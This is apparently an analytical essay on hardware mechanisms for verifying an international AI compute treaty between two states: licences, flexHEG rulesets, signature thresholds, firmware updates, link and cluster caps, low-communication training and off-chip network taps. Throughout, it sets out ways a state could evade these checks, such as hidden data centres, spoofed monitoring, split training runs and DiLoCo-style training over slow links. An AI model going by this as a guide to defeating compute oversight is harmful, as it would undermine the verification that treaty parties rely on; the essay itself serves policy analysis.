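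Licensing also fails if A doesn't know that the chips are missing. B could move 1,000 chips to a secret site and pass their licence requests through the declared data centre, since requests and licences can travel by any channel. A would need location checks as well. "Region locking", which combines licensing with location checks, stops a chip unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved landmark server. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as less open to abuse than individual licences. The owner of the servers can decide where chips may run but cannot single out particular chips in the same place.

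Speed is another reason for enforcement. At full speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Daily reports would reveal the run only after it had finished, and a one-day licence would not stop it. A ruleset could halt the run at the limit if the device tracked the combined computation of all the chips and not just its own.

A ruleset would also make it harder for B to leave the treaty suddenly. B could stop sending reports at any time, but it could not rewrite the rules in its chips unless the other approvers agreed. To escape those rules, it would have to produce new AI chips without the enforcement hardware, which would give A time to respond. According to the paper, no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips in 2025.

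This advantage depends on the hardware withstanding open attack, because visible signs of tampering would not deter a state that was leaving the treaty anyway. The ruleset also has no effect on older chips that lack the necessary hardware.

### The two-signatory dilemma

The remaining problem is who signs the licence. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technical feasibility of treaty mechanisms and leave aside conflicts over sovereignty, but those conflicts determine whether B would accept a licence. The following argument is an inference from the signature rules in the proposals, not a result from any of the papers.

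Suppose A and B are the only approvers and every chip needs a licence. If one signature is enough, B can renew the licences for its own chips even if A refuses to sign. If both must sign, A can stop a violation by withholding its signature. It can also shut down B's chips when B has done nothing wrong, and B can do the same to A.

Adding more approvers doesn't remove the conflict. If a licence needs k signatures from n approvers, A alone can stop B's chips only when the other n − 1 signatures are not enough, which requires k = n. B is safe from A acting alone only when those n − 1 signatures are enough, which requires k to be at most n − 1. No value of k meets both conditions, so any scheme that lets A enforce the treaty alone also lets it abuse its key alone.

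Adding a third approver, C, allows a rule under which neither A nor B can decide alone. If any two of the three signatures are enough, B needs a partner to keep its chips running and A needs a partner to stop them, so what the rule achieves depends on how C acts.

| How C uses its key | Can A stop a violation by B? | Can A shut down B's chips without a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Always signs for B | No | No |
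| Always follows A | Yes | Yes |
| Does not answer | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses only if there is proof of a violation | Yes, with proof | No |

Only the arrangement in the last row gives both states what they want. It requires C to be independent, to stay reachable, and to have evidence it can assess, so the treaty would still need signed reports or inspections. If C stopped responding, B would again need A's signature for every renewal. C would also gain power over both rivals, because it could side with either against the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a bloc of smaller states could act as a collective approver. A bloc might be harder to pressure than one state, but also slower to respond.

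A longer licence gives B more time to negotiate if A refuses to renew it, but also more time to cheat. A one-month licence would protect B's 10,000 chips from a sudden shutdown, but in that month they could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the banned level. A ruleset eases this conflict because the chips keep enforcing the existing limit between renewals. The rules can last for months without letting B exceed the limit, unless B finds a way around them.

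Some people might want the two-signature rule because it gives each side leverage over the other. The paper discusses a "mutual veto", in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing power. The blocs would not normally use the veto, but a state that was falling behind in AI could threaten to use it to press the leader to slow down or share technology. The threat would be uneven if one state depended more on its chips. If A had 100,000 chips and B had 10,000, A would lose ten times as much computing power as B in a mutual shutdown. A would have good reason to reject such a treaty while it was ahead.

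### Withheld renewals and secret extensions

A could exploit its key without shutting everything down. Each operating licence names a device, so A could refuse licences only to the chips of B's leading laboratory, or delay renewals during a crisis. A could also learn from the licence requests roughly how much each of B's chips was computing. A flexHEG ruleset exposes B less between renewals, but an approver could still refuse to sign the next version and let the current one expire.

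The main remedy in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is to make the old rules easier to extend, but with only two approvers this leads back to the dilemma. A majority of two requires both signatures, so A could still let B's chips lock by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, B could extend the old rules indefinitely. B's chips would still have to obey those rules, unlike chips under a licence that B could renew alone, but A could no longer tighten the limits or close a loophole that B had found.

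If two of three approvers must agree, A could not lock B's chips alone, but A and C could together. The paper acknowledges this danger but notes that some might welcome the pressure, for example to make a reluctant state share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

Easy extensions would also let B publicly sign stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect that new rules existed. Attestation would show which version B's declared chips were running, but B could claim that the hidden chips had been lost. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, B would need C's help.

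Another remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, a device that would number every update and extension it signed and would not sign two that conflicted. This is the most attractive of these remedies because it would preserve enforcement without giving A any new power to shut B down. The details still need research, and A would have to be sure that B had no copy of B's key outside the device.

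### Hostile rules and a state that escapes them

A veto over new rules protects B from rules aimed at its chips. If B could also extend the old rules without A, A could not punish B for refusing new ones. But B could then block every stricter rule, including one meant to address a newly discovered danger. The paper warns that under unanimity, the approver most willing to take risks sets the limit for everyone, and that a larger group is more likely to include a risk-tolerant state. It also considers rules that restrict what future updates may contain.

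The hardest case is when a state escapes the rules and then uses its veto to keep others under them. Suppose B secretly finds a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips. B could then refuse to sign any update or extension. If all approvers had to sign extensions too, A's chips would lock when the current version expired, while B's kept running.

Letting A extend the old rules by itself would prevent the shutdown, but A's 100,000 chips would still be limited to training runs of at most 10^24 FLOP. B could complete a training run 26 times that size in a month with 10,000 chips. To catch up, A would need the power to lift the rules from its own chips. B would have to be given the same power, and either state could then leave the treaty suddenly, which the ruleset was supposed to prevent.

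None of the proposal's signature rules solves this. The paper concludes that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make a ruleset-based agreement unacceptable to many key states. Under a verification-based agreement, A could simply stop complying if B violated it.

### A guaranteed minimum of computation

The flexHEG papers also propose a baseline ruleset, a set of permissions that no approver can withdraw. If the current rules expired, the device would fall back to this baseline instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights for computation.

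One kind of baseline would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips with slow enough links to the outside. A group of 16 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, would need almost two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A group of 400 would need 29 days. B could also try to combine the results of many small groups, so the limit on link speed matters as much as the limit on group size.

Another kind would permanently allow certain approved work, such as running models that the approvers have confirmed to be safe. Hospitals and companies in B could then keep using their AI systems even if A refused to sign anything. The paper also considers applying the veto only to research chips, while deployment chips would run under a baseline that prevented their use for research.

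This remedy protects B from a complete shutdown better than the others do, but the size of the minimum creates a new conflict. If the minimum allowed B to train frontier models, A would have nothing left to enforce. If it allowed only small experiments and existing services, A could still halt B's frontier research. A simple speed limit is a poor compromise. RAND's 1% fallback would disrupt most of B's ordinary services, yet 100,000 chips under that limit could still reach the banned level in 12 days.

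Because approvers could not reliably patch the baseline, its mistakes would be permanent too. B could keep running an approved model even if it turned out to be dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the baseline is too difficult for early flexHEG devices. It also says that even if engineers could build the baseline, major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

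## Whether a firmware update can turn reporting into control

B could try to avoid all these problems by accepting only chips that sign reports. Whether such chips stay harmless depends on their firmware. A licence check is a fairly short program, and a reporting chip already contains much of the hardware it needs. Secure boot can check signatures, and the counter behind the usage reports can serve as a meter. Petrie considers a firmware licence the fastest hardware-backed off-switch to deploy, because it uses security hardware that chips already have.

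### Four updates to B's chips

Suppose B has 100,000 signing-only chips and a manufacturer under A's control holds the firmware-signing key. Each step in the following hypothetical sequence uses a function from the proposals.

1. The first update fixes an error in the reports and adds a more accurate usage counter.
2. The second adds a program that can check licences from A but leaves it switched off.
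3. The third gives the firmware a lifetime of three months, after which the chip stops until B installs a newer version. A explains that this will get security fixes installed quickly.
4. The fourth switches on the licence check.

B could refuse any of the first three updates and keep its chips running. Once it has installed the third, it has to accept the fourth or lose the use of its chips, because rollback protection prevents a return to the second. The chips still sign the same reports, and their hardware has not changed.

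A does not need the fourth update, since it could stop signing new versions. If the three months ran from the day of installation and B had spread its installations evenly, about 1,100 chips would stop each day. If the version had a fixed expiry date, all 100,000 would stop at once. Petrie and colleagues would let later updates shorten or lengthen the interval.

A therefore has two separate powers, one over the content of the firmware and one over its expiry.

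| Who must sign B's firmware | Does it expire? | What A can do |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | No | Offer a version with a lock, which B can refuse |
| A alone | Yes | Force a lock on B, or stop the chips by signing nothing |
| A and B | No | Block B's patches, but not add a lock or stop the chips |
| A and B | Yes | Stop the chips by signing nothing, but not add a lock |

B might install a lock without noticing it. *CROSSCON* (2024), on a security system for connected devices, points out that a signature guarantees nothing about what an update does. To check for a lock, B would need to read the source code and confirm that the manufacturer had built the signed file from it. Petrie and Aarne expect this audit to be harder on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. A lock could also be a deliberate flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*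 advises against letting one bloc supply the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because hidden flaws in the licence mechanism might let the supplier restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

Whether an update can turn reporting into control also depends on where the reporting processor sits. A processor that only watches traffic from the side cannot block it, whatever firmware it runs. The flexHEG interlock sits in the data path to make the reports harder to falsify, but this position also lets a later update stop the chip. Moving the reporting processor to the side would protect B only if A had no authority over the accelerator's own firmware, because that firmware could also stop the chip.

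An update that could trigger the anti-tampering system would be even worse, because the damage might be permanent. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, suggested destroying a chip with nanothermite, a fast-burning explosive mixture, if someone tampered with it. It also considered a circuit that would set off the charge when the power failed. Petrie and colleagues propose blowing microscopic fuses instead, and keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. B would have to check the hardware to confirm that the two are separate.

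### Rules that would bind later rules

The flexHEG idea came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist and co-author of Petrie and colleagues' paper. In his original vision, every device would automatically enforce an internationally agreed ruleset, with no software bugs and complete protection against tampering. Devices would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were.

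The rules also had to be easy to change. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such hardware, suggested that new policies might arrive every ten minutes to let governments respond to an AI emergency. At that rate, B would receive up to 144 policies a day, any of which might add a lock or a duty to report. The signers could also change who was allowed to sign.

The vision therefore allowed an update to permanently exclude certain kinds of later policy. Dalrymple also wanted owners to be able to trust the hardware to protect the secrecy and integrity of their data, whatever later firmware did. His requirements gave them less protection against losing the use of their chips. The governing authority could block computations as long as it disclosed the policy, so he ruled out only a secret shutdown mechanism. A published rule that stopped B's chips would meet his requirements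 unless an earlier update had excluded such rules.

Petrie and colleagues concluded in 2025 that restricting future updates was most likely not feasible, at least for early devices. The chip would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", "phoning home" (reporting to an authority) and "kill switch".

A kill switch is hard to define. If it is a rule that stops the chip when A sends a message, A can instead use a licence, which stops the chip when A sends nothing. A definition that covers every rule that depends on a message from A would also rule out location checks against A's landmark servers. That might be justified, since Petrie and colleagues note that a landmark could shut down a particular chip by not answering it. But A could still write a rule that needs no messages and bans a cluster size that only B uses. A definition that covers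 every rule that can stop a chip would rule out the FLOP limit, which is the reason for having a ruleset.

The language has to be general enough to express rules for technology that does not exist yet, but simple enough for people to work out what a rule could do. In an ordinary programming language, no checker can always tell whether a program will eventually lock the chip. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt.

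Each chip would also need a lowest layer of firmware that checked every update against the restrictions. This layer would have to be permanent, because an update that could change it could also delete the restrictions. An error in it might let through a kill switch or block a necessary repair for as long as the chip was in use.

Dalrymple is more optimistic about writing code without such errors. He cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. HACMS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, and Dalrymple expects AI to make this much cheaper. Cheaper verification would help with the lowest layer but not with the definition, because even a perfectly verified checker would let the wrong updates through if its definition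 of "kill switch" were poor.

Petrie and colleagues also see little guarantee that the states with the power to set rules would choose to limit that power. The promised privacy would be hard to deliver at first, because early devices would need occasional inspections for tampering, and inspectors would need a register of who held each device and where.

### Reports without forced updates

Petrie and colleagues decided that using the devices only for verification, with no mechanism for forcing updates, was probably the best way to keep the spirit of the original vision. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple also emphasize proving claims about AI development and use without exposing sensitive information.

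Petrie and Aarne say voluntary updates are enough for this purpose because each report shows which set of guarantees it relies on. If A wants B to use version 8 and B stays on version 7, A can see this and decide how far to trust B's reports. A treaty could still require prompt updates and let other states retaliate if B fell behind, but B's chips would keep running during the dispute.

This protects B only if the factory firmware has no expiry date and the chip can start without a message from outside. B should confirm both before it fills a data centre with the chips.

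If A also wants a promise about the future, Petrie and colleagues propose "binding commitments". B locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and cannot release them early, and A can verify that the lock is in place. Neither state gets a key to the other's chips. Each would probably want the other to go first, so the paper suggests taking turns with small groups of devices. If A and B took turns locking 5,000 chips, the difference between their totals would never exceed 5,000. The two states could also promise to renew well before the end. With six-month commitments and renewal due after four months, a state that planned to leave would give the other state two months' warning.

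This arrangement puts a working lock in B's firmware. B has to be sure that only B can activate the lock and that no update can give A that ability.

### What each safeguard costs

Letting the owner refuse updates is the simplest protection against a new lock, but it leaves flaws in place. *CROSSCON* cites an analysis of more than a million connected devices whose installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Data-centre operators may update faster, but B would have no reason to hurry if a flaw in the old version let B falsify its reports. Refusing updates can also hurt B. If A put an urgent security fix and a licence check into the same update, B would have to accept the check or leave the security flaw unfixed.

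*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a "ratchet", under which updates can make a chip's rules more permissive but never stricter. A signing-only chip under this scheme could never acquire a licence check. The paper notes that voluntary updates have nearly the same effect, since owners can choose to install only the versions that give them more options. Voluntary updates also avoid the need to define "looser" in terms a machine can apply, because B judges each update itself.

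However, the ratchet makes many repairs impossible without B's consent. Suppose the first ruleset limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, but an error makes the chips count only half of their operations, so the real limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Correcting the error would halve the compute B could use in a training run, so B could refuse the correction for as long as it used the chips.

Designers could allow for such errors by starting with very strict rules. The paper describes a scenario in which, after a serious AI incident, states introduce chips that would run workloads above a moderate FLOP threshold only if they were approved, and add exceptions over time. This might be tolerable at first because nearly all existing chips would be unrestricted. But better algorithms could eventually make training runs below the original threshold dangerous, and nobody could lower it.

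If firmware updates needed both states' signatures, the states could still agree to stricter rules and repairs. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a solar inverter installs new firmware only after the manufacturer's quality department, the site's operating team and the site's owner have all signed. If B had the owner's role for AI chips, A could not add a lock without B's consent. But A could refuse to sign a patch that B needs, and B could refuse one that would close a loophole in its reports.

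A vote by a larger group of signers reduces the risk of deadlock but may leave B exposed. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) describes meters that accept firmware approved by a consortium. The manufacturer publishes a hash of the new version, waits for a cooldown period, and then collects a joint signature from enough other members. The design also includes a veto. The cooldown would give B's experts time to check the new version for a lock, but a known flaw would stay unpatched while they looked.

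The consortium can also change its membership. The meter's permanent memory holds the first consortium's public key, and each consortium signs the key of the next. Petrie and Aarne would also allow a flexHEG update to change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. If such changes needed only a majority, A and its allies could remove B from the list and then approve a lock without B's signature. B's veto therefore has to cover changes to the signing rules as well as to the firmware.

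Rollback protection mainly helps A. It stops B from installing the newest version, sending A a report to prove it, and then secretly returning to an older version with a flaw it can exploit. It also stops B from undoing an update that turns out to contain a lock. B could try each new version on 100 chips before installing it on the other 99,900. This would reveal a lock that acted within the trial period, but not one that waited for a later date or a particular message.

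Permanent code protects B most firmly against later changes. If the whole reporting program is in read-only memory, nobody can add a licence check to it. But nobody can repair it either, and the US non-profit MITRE includes firmware that users cannot patch in its catalogue of common security weaknesses. A single flaw that allowed B to forge reports could make the reports from all 100,000 chips worthless until B replaced the hardware. A small permanent layer would contain fewer mistakes, but it would leave more of the chip's behaviour to firmware that signers could change.

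B must also trust that the chip contains no hidden disabling circuit, since restrictions on firmware would not remove one. *Kill switches*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, stresses how difficult it is to check hardware for such devices.

A could avoid the dispute over firmware by collecting its evidence outside the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes recording evidence with taps on the network cables and evaluating it on separate equipment. Like Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, this system doesn't require chips that both states trust, so A doesn't need authority over the firmware in B's accelerators. But B would have to accept more guards and inspections in its buildings.

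### Control through other people's software

A could still put pressure on B through customers who rely on the chips' reports. Suppose a foreign company rents 40,000 of B's chips to run an AI model. To prevent theft of the model, the company's software sends the decryption key only to chips that pass attestation, and it uses A's service to check the chips' certificates. If A revokes the certificates, the software withholds the key, and the company has no more use for the chips. The 60,000 chips that run B's own models keep working, because B can remove the check from its own software.

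A could use the same service to make a voluntary update compulsory in practice. It could take version 7 off the list of approved firmware and approve only version 8, which contains a licence check. B could keep version 7, but it would lose every customer whose software follows A's list.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar method as a safety measure. Research chips would send advanced models only to devices with newer firmware that could control how people used those models. States could then add new controls to a loosening-only scheme without forcing anyone to update. The method would put pressure on B if B depended on A's models, but much less pressure if B had good models of its own.

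B could ask its customers to accept certificates from several authorities, so that A alone could not exclude B's chips. But companies based in A might not be free to agree. The change would also weaken justified revocations, such as those made after someone extracts a chip's key and uses it to forge reports.

Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer in A could place an AI model on B's flexHEG devices. B could then use the model privately and permanently but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Dalrymple contrasts this with access over the internet, which the provider can cut off at any time. But A could not recall the model once it was on B's devices, even if it later proved dangerous, and Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's full potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release.

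## Chips and devices built for one fixed rule

The dispute over firmware would disappear if the treaty's rule were built into the circuit and nothing could change it. Such a chip takes no licences or updates, so A could not turn it against B later. But the rule has to concern something a simple circuit can measure, such as operations, linked chips or bytes per second. Such a circuit can't recognise a model that would help someone plan a cyberattack. Designers could therefore fix only limits on links, cluster size and computation at manufacture, and these only roughly track the dangers that worry the two states.

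### RAND's Fixed Set

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the Fixed Set, which has fast links inside an approved group and slow links to everything else. One speed under discussion for the slow links is 1 GB per second.

The limit relies on a difference between training a model and running a finished one, which is called inference. In a large training run, many copies of the model work through different data, and after each step they have to combine their gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters) before starting the next. During inference, each copy answers its own users and doesn't need the others' results.

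Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give figures for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each copy has to send and receive

671 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes

of gradients after every step, and a step takes roughly 10 seconds. Suppose that each copy fills one group and the group has a single outside connection of 1 GB per second. The transfer then takes 1,340 seconds, or 22 minutes. Each step takes about 135 times as long as before, and a 60-day training run would last 22 years. Inference needs far less. A group of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, would send about 1.4 MB per second, or 1/700 of the limit.

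The result depends heavily on how the rule defines the connection. If every chip had its own allowance of 1 GB per second, the 72 chips could share the transfer and finish it in 19 seconds. Training would then take only about three times as long.

The Fixed Set does not restrict what happens inside a group, so B could still train any model that one group can handle. The Fixed Set might also fail to stop reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as mostly inference, with a small amount of ordinary training.

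If permanent wiring defines the group, no outsider holds a key, but hardware failures complicate this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates from Meta's records that a large training run had one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a group of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days. B could repair many of these failures but would have to replace some chips, and a group with permanent membership would shrink each time it lost one. Anyone who could admit new chips would hold a key after all, and A could use that key to wear down B's groups by refusing replacements.

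The limit can also be placed outside the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest slow cables or physical separation between groups, which they think states could introduce in under a year. They expect limits inside the chips to require several years of research and manufacturers' cooperation. Cables are quicker to install but easier to swap, so A would have to keep inspecting them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text inference sent around 10 KB. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time. All their inference workloads stayed below that limit except when the servers first loaded a model. A limit of 1 GB per second would have slowed their training run only two- or threefold. The test shows that the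 two kinds of traffic differ, at least on small machines, but it leaves open whether B could cheat. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to spoof.

### Caps on cluster size and on total FLOP

A cap on cluster size limits how many chips can work together. If the cap allows N chips and each performs R FLOP per second, a run of C FLOP takes at least C ÷ (N × R) seconds. With 100 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With chips ten times as fast, the minimum would fall to less than 12 days. Manufacturers would therefore have to lower the cap with each new generation, and nobody could lower it in chips already sold.

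The cap blocks fast training on many linked chips, but it allows slow training and any number of separate runs at the same time. No outsider needs a key. However, the chips also need a link limit, because B could otherwise connect many small clusters through ordinary network ports.

No cap on a chip's total FLOP works well, although such a rule looks simpler because the chip could count its operations and stop for good at a fixed number. Suppose again that B has 10,000 chips and that the treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To rule out such a run, each chip could have a lifetime allowance of only 10^20 FLOP, which it would use up in 28 hours at full speed. An allowance large enough for five years of work would let the 10,000 chips together perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1,600 times the limit.

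A useful FLOP cap therefore has to apply to each training run, and the chips have to identify which calculations belong to the same run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would do this with flexHEG receipts. Under their proposal, a governing body would set the thresholds, certify the hardware and authorise firmware updates. An outsider would then hold a key to B's chips again, with the same risks as any firmware-signing key. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that B could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap.

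| Rule | What it blocks | What it lets through | Does an outsider keep a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Set | Frequent exchange of gradients between groups | Inference, training inside a group | No, unless someone has to admit replacement chips |
| Cap on cluster size | Fast runs on many linked chips | Slow runs, many separate runs | No |
| Lifetime FLOP cap for each chip | All further work on a chip that has reached it | Large runs spread over enough chips | No |
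| FLOP cap for each training run | Runs that the devices can recognise as too large | Runs split into pieces that the devices fail to connect | Yes, if firmware does the counting |

### Training over slow links

The example of the 22-year training run assumes that the groups exchange gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average the changes. If they exchange data every 500 steps, the model in the example trains for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and each exchange takes 1,340 seconds. A limit of 1 GB per second would then lengthen the run by 27% instead of multiplying its length by 135.

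Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, which cut the traffic between their servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining exchanges came in spikes of up to 0.2 GB per second. An alarm set at 1 MB per second caught these easily, but a limit of 1 GB per second would hardly have affected them.

Since 2023, researchers have improved the method by sending the model in fragments while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a version that lets each group of chips work at its own speed and continues without groups that fail. It matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and it could combine different generations of chips.

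As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo that Rahman had found was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Training it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. Its developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Compressing the data and exchanging it rarely reduce bandwidth use independently, so their effects multiply.

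The copies still drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a loss of quality when the groups combine them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the remaining delays by letting the copies differ slightly after each exchange, and *LACCO* (November 2026) overlaps communication with computation for the same purpose. Rahman concludes from a simulation that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold, but the simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments.

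Memory may be a more durable barrier than bandwidth. DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model, and training takes several times as much memory as inference. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* therefore proposes dividing a data centre into pods of 72 chips, with each pod just large enough to run today's biggest models and limited to 125 MB per second. Routers would send requests to pods at random, so that a pod could not easily pass its intermediate results to a chosen partner.

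Lucid Computing estimates that a single training copy of a model ten times larger than today's biggest would fill at least 36 pods, and that training it would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long as usual. The company scales this multiple inversely with the speed limit, so a limit of 1 GB per second would reduce it to about 44. An AI model did the underlying analysis, and the company has not yet built the system. The design doesn't prevent B from training a model small enough to fit in one pod.

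All this weakens the case for a permanent limit. A chip sold today may run for years, and its link limit would have to withstand training methods that nobody has invented yet. A limit of 1 GB per second is already too loose for models that fit inside a group. A limit of 1 MB per second would hold for longer but could interfere with lawful services. Image generation on the two small test servers already peaked at 700 KB per second. If inference comes to need more bandwidth while training needs less, no fixed limit will separate them. Al Ramiah and colleagues reached a similar judgement in 2025, recommending fixed sets only in combination with mechanisms that track total computation.

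### Recording devices outside the chip

A device on the network cable can record traffic without checking immediately whether it is allowed. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of off-chip device that states might add to existing data centres: network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, such as power meters, which help with compute accounting. The reruns of B's declared work would take place on "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both states can physically secure.

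Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a state could get around these devices. They would therefore combine the devices with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, so that B would have to defeat several independent checks.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also combine narrow-purpose devices in the data centres with a separate data centre that both states have verified. They deliberately assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so they would monitor small data centres as well as large ones. They think such a system could be ready within a few years with serious effort.

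*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how the two parts work together. While B's chips compute, the devices produce cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, which identify the data without revealing it. B later brings the data to a neutral site that both states oversee. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, run A's tests and release only the results. A can also keep its tests secret so that B can't prepare its models to pass them.

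Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, puts the checking room inside B's data centre so that B's secrets never leave the building. As in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, taps hash all passing traffic, and A later demands the data behind some of the hashes. The taps don't detect where a file begins or what it contains, so B lists what each stretch of hashes stands for.

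In the checking room, at least three separate computers examine the data. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The computers rerun the calculation and compare their verdicts, and only a verdict they all agree on leaves the room.

If B can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the states have to investigate, because a technical fault could also be the cause. They have to limit how many faults they tolerate, since a deliberate fault in A's computer could leak one bit of secret information.

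Rerunning a large model requires a powerful accelerator, which A may not trust. In Cankaya's design, A's small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the output that B claimed, so sabotaged hardware can't simply copy that output.

### Why the two states share only glass

In 2026 Cankaya's design was also given the name "Glass Perimeter", because the two states' electronics never touch and only light passes between them through optical fibre. The design is based on the argument that rivals will not trust the same chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that determine how transistors conduct. This left the layout unchanged and would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya's overview, nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust,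 and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

A and B would therefore each use processors from their own supply chains and share only parts without any logic. The simplest optical splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so inspectors from both sides can see how it works. As in the gateway, the splitter lets B check everything A's taps send out.

This is a serious argument against a shared security processor such as the one in flexHEG. It is weaker against a very small fixed circuit, because the arms-control work got furthest with extremely simple chips. But a network tap is more complex than that, since it needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. According to the overview, securing such processors for even one state takes years.

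None of these recording devices can stop a computation. If one of A's taps fails, B's servers keep running and A loses evidence. The tap's private key is a signing-only key, so a thief could forge records but could not switch off a chip. A traffic limiter, by contrast, sits in the path of the data. Lucid Computing suggests that each state could build its own limiter and connect the two in series. If A's limiter contained a hidden off-switch, A could cut B's pods off from the network. A passive tap protects B better, but A would have to respond to a violation by other means.

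The recording devices also work better for inference than for training. For inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, and the taps record mostly requests and answers. Monitoring training requires either a much larger group or taps on the fastest internal links, where the devices could probably record only random samples. Low-communication training might make this easier. If each group of accelerators works alone for hundreds of steps, auditors could rerun one group's share without reconstructing the whole data centre's work.

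B might also hide a model inside a monitored group and run it there. A could check for this by having the group's memory filled with random data and then demanding random pieces of it within a time limit. If part of the memory held something else, the answers would be wrong or late. Cankaya's overview estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks. Nobody has yet shown that a timing check over the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

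The location of the checking room involves another trade-off. A room in every data centre keeps B's data at home, but B then has to guard many places where A's equipment handles B's secrets. A single neutral site is easier to guard, but B has to transport its data there. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for either, because they let B prove that a calculation is correct without showing the data to any of A's devices. They are still slow, and in one demonstration the overview cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100.

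### How many devices to take apart

A and B also need to know that the devices they install match the agreed design, so they would take a random sample apart. As with the factory samples for flexHEG, if 1,000 devices were altered, testing one device in 1,000 would have only a 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing three in 1,000 would raise this to 95%. If only 100 devices were altered, the states would have to test about 3% of all devices to have a 95% chance.

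Such testing is expensive for AI chips. Taking apart 3% of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $90 million. Taps should be much cheaper, and there would be fewer of them. With one tap per group of 72 chips, 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 taps. Testing one in 1,000 would mean testing only one or two taps, which is too few. Testing about 30 would probably be enough to expose tampering with 10% of them, as in the earlier example of tampered chips.

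The test might miss a device altered only in its dopants. And sampling can only show that the devices were sound on the day of the test, so the states would have to guard them afterwards or keep testing.

### Small circuits and ageing rules

The best argument for fixed function is that a small circuit leaves little room for a hidden weakness. Cankaya cites a prototype device that checks a processor's output before releasing it and needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Experts from both states could read a design that short in full. An H100, by comparison, has 80 billion transistors. If a device also has no way to receive new instructions, a thief or a hostile government can't later turn a limit on training into an off-switch.

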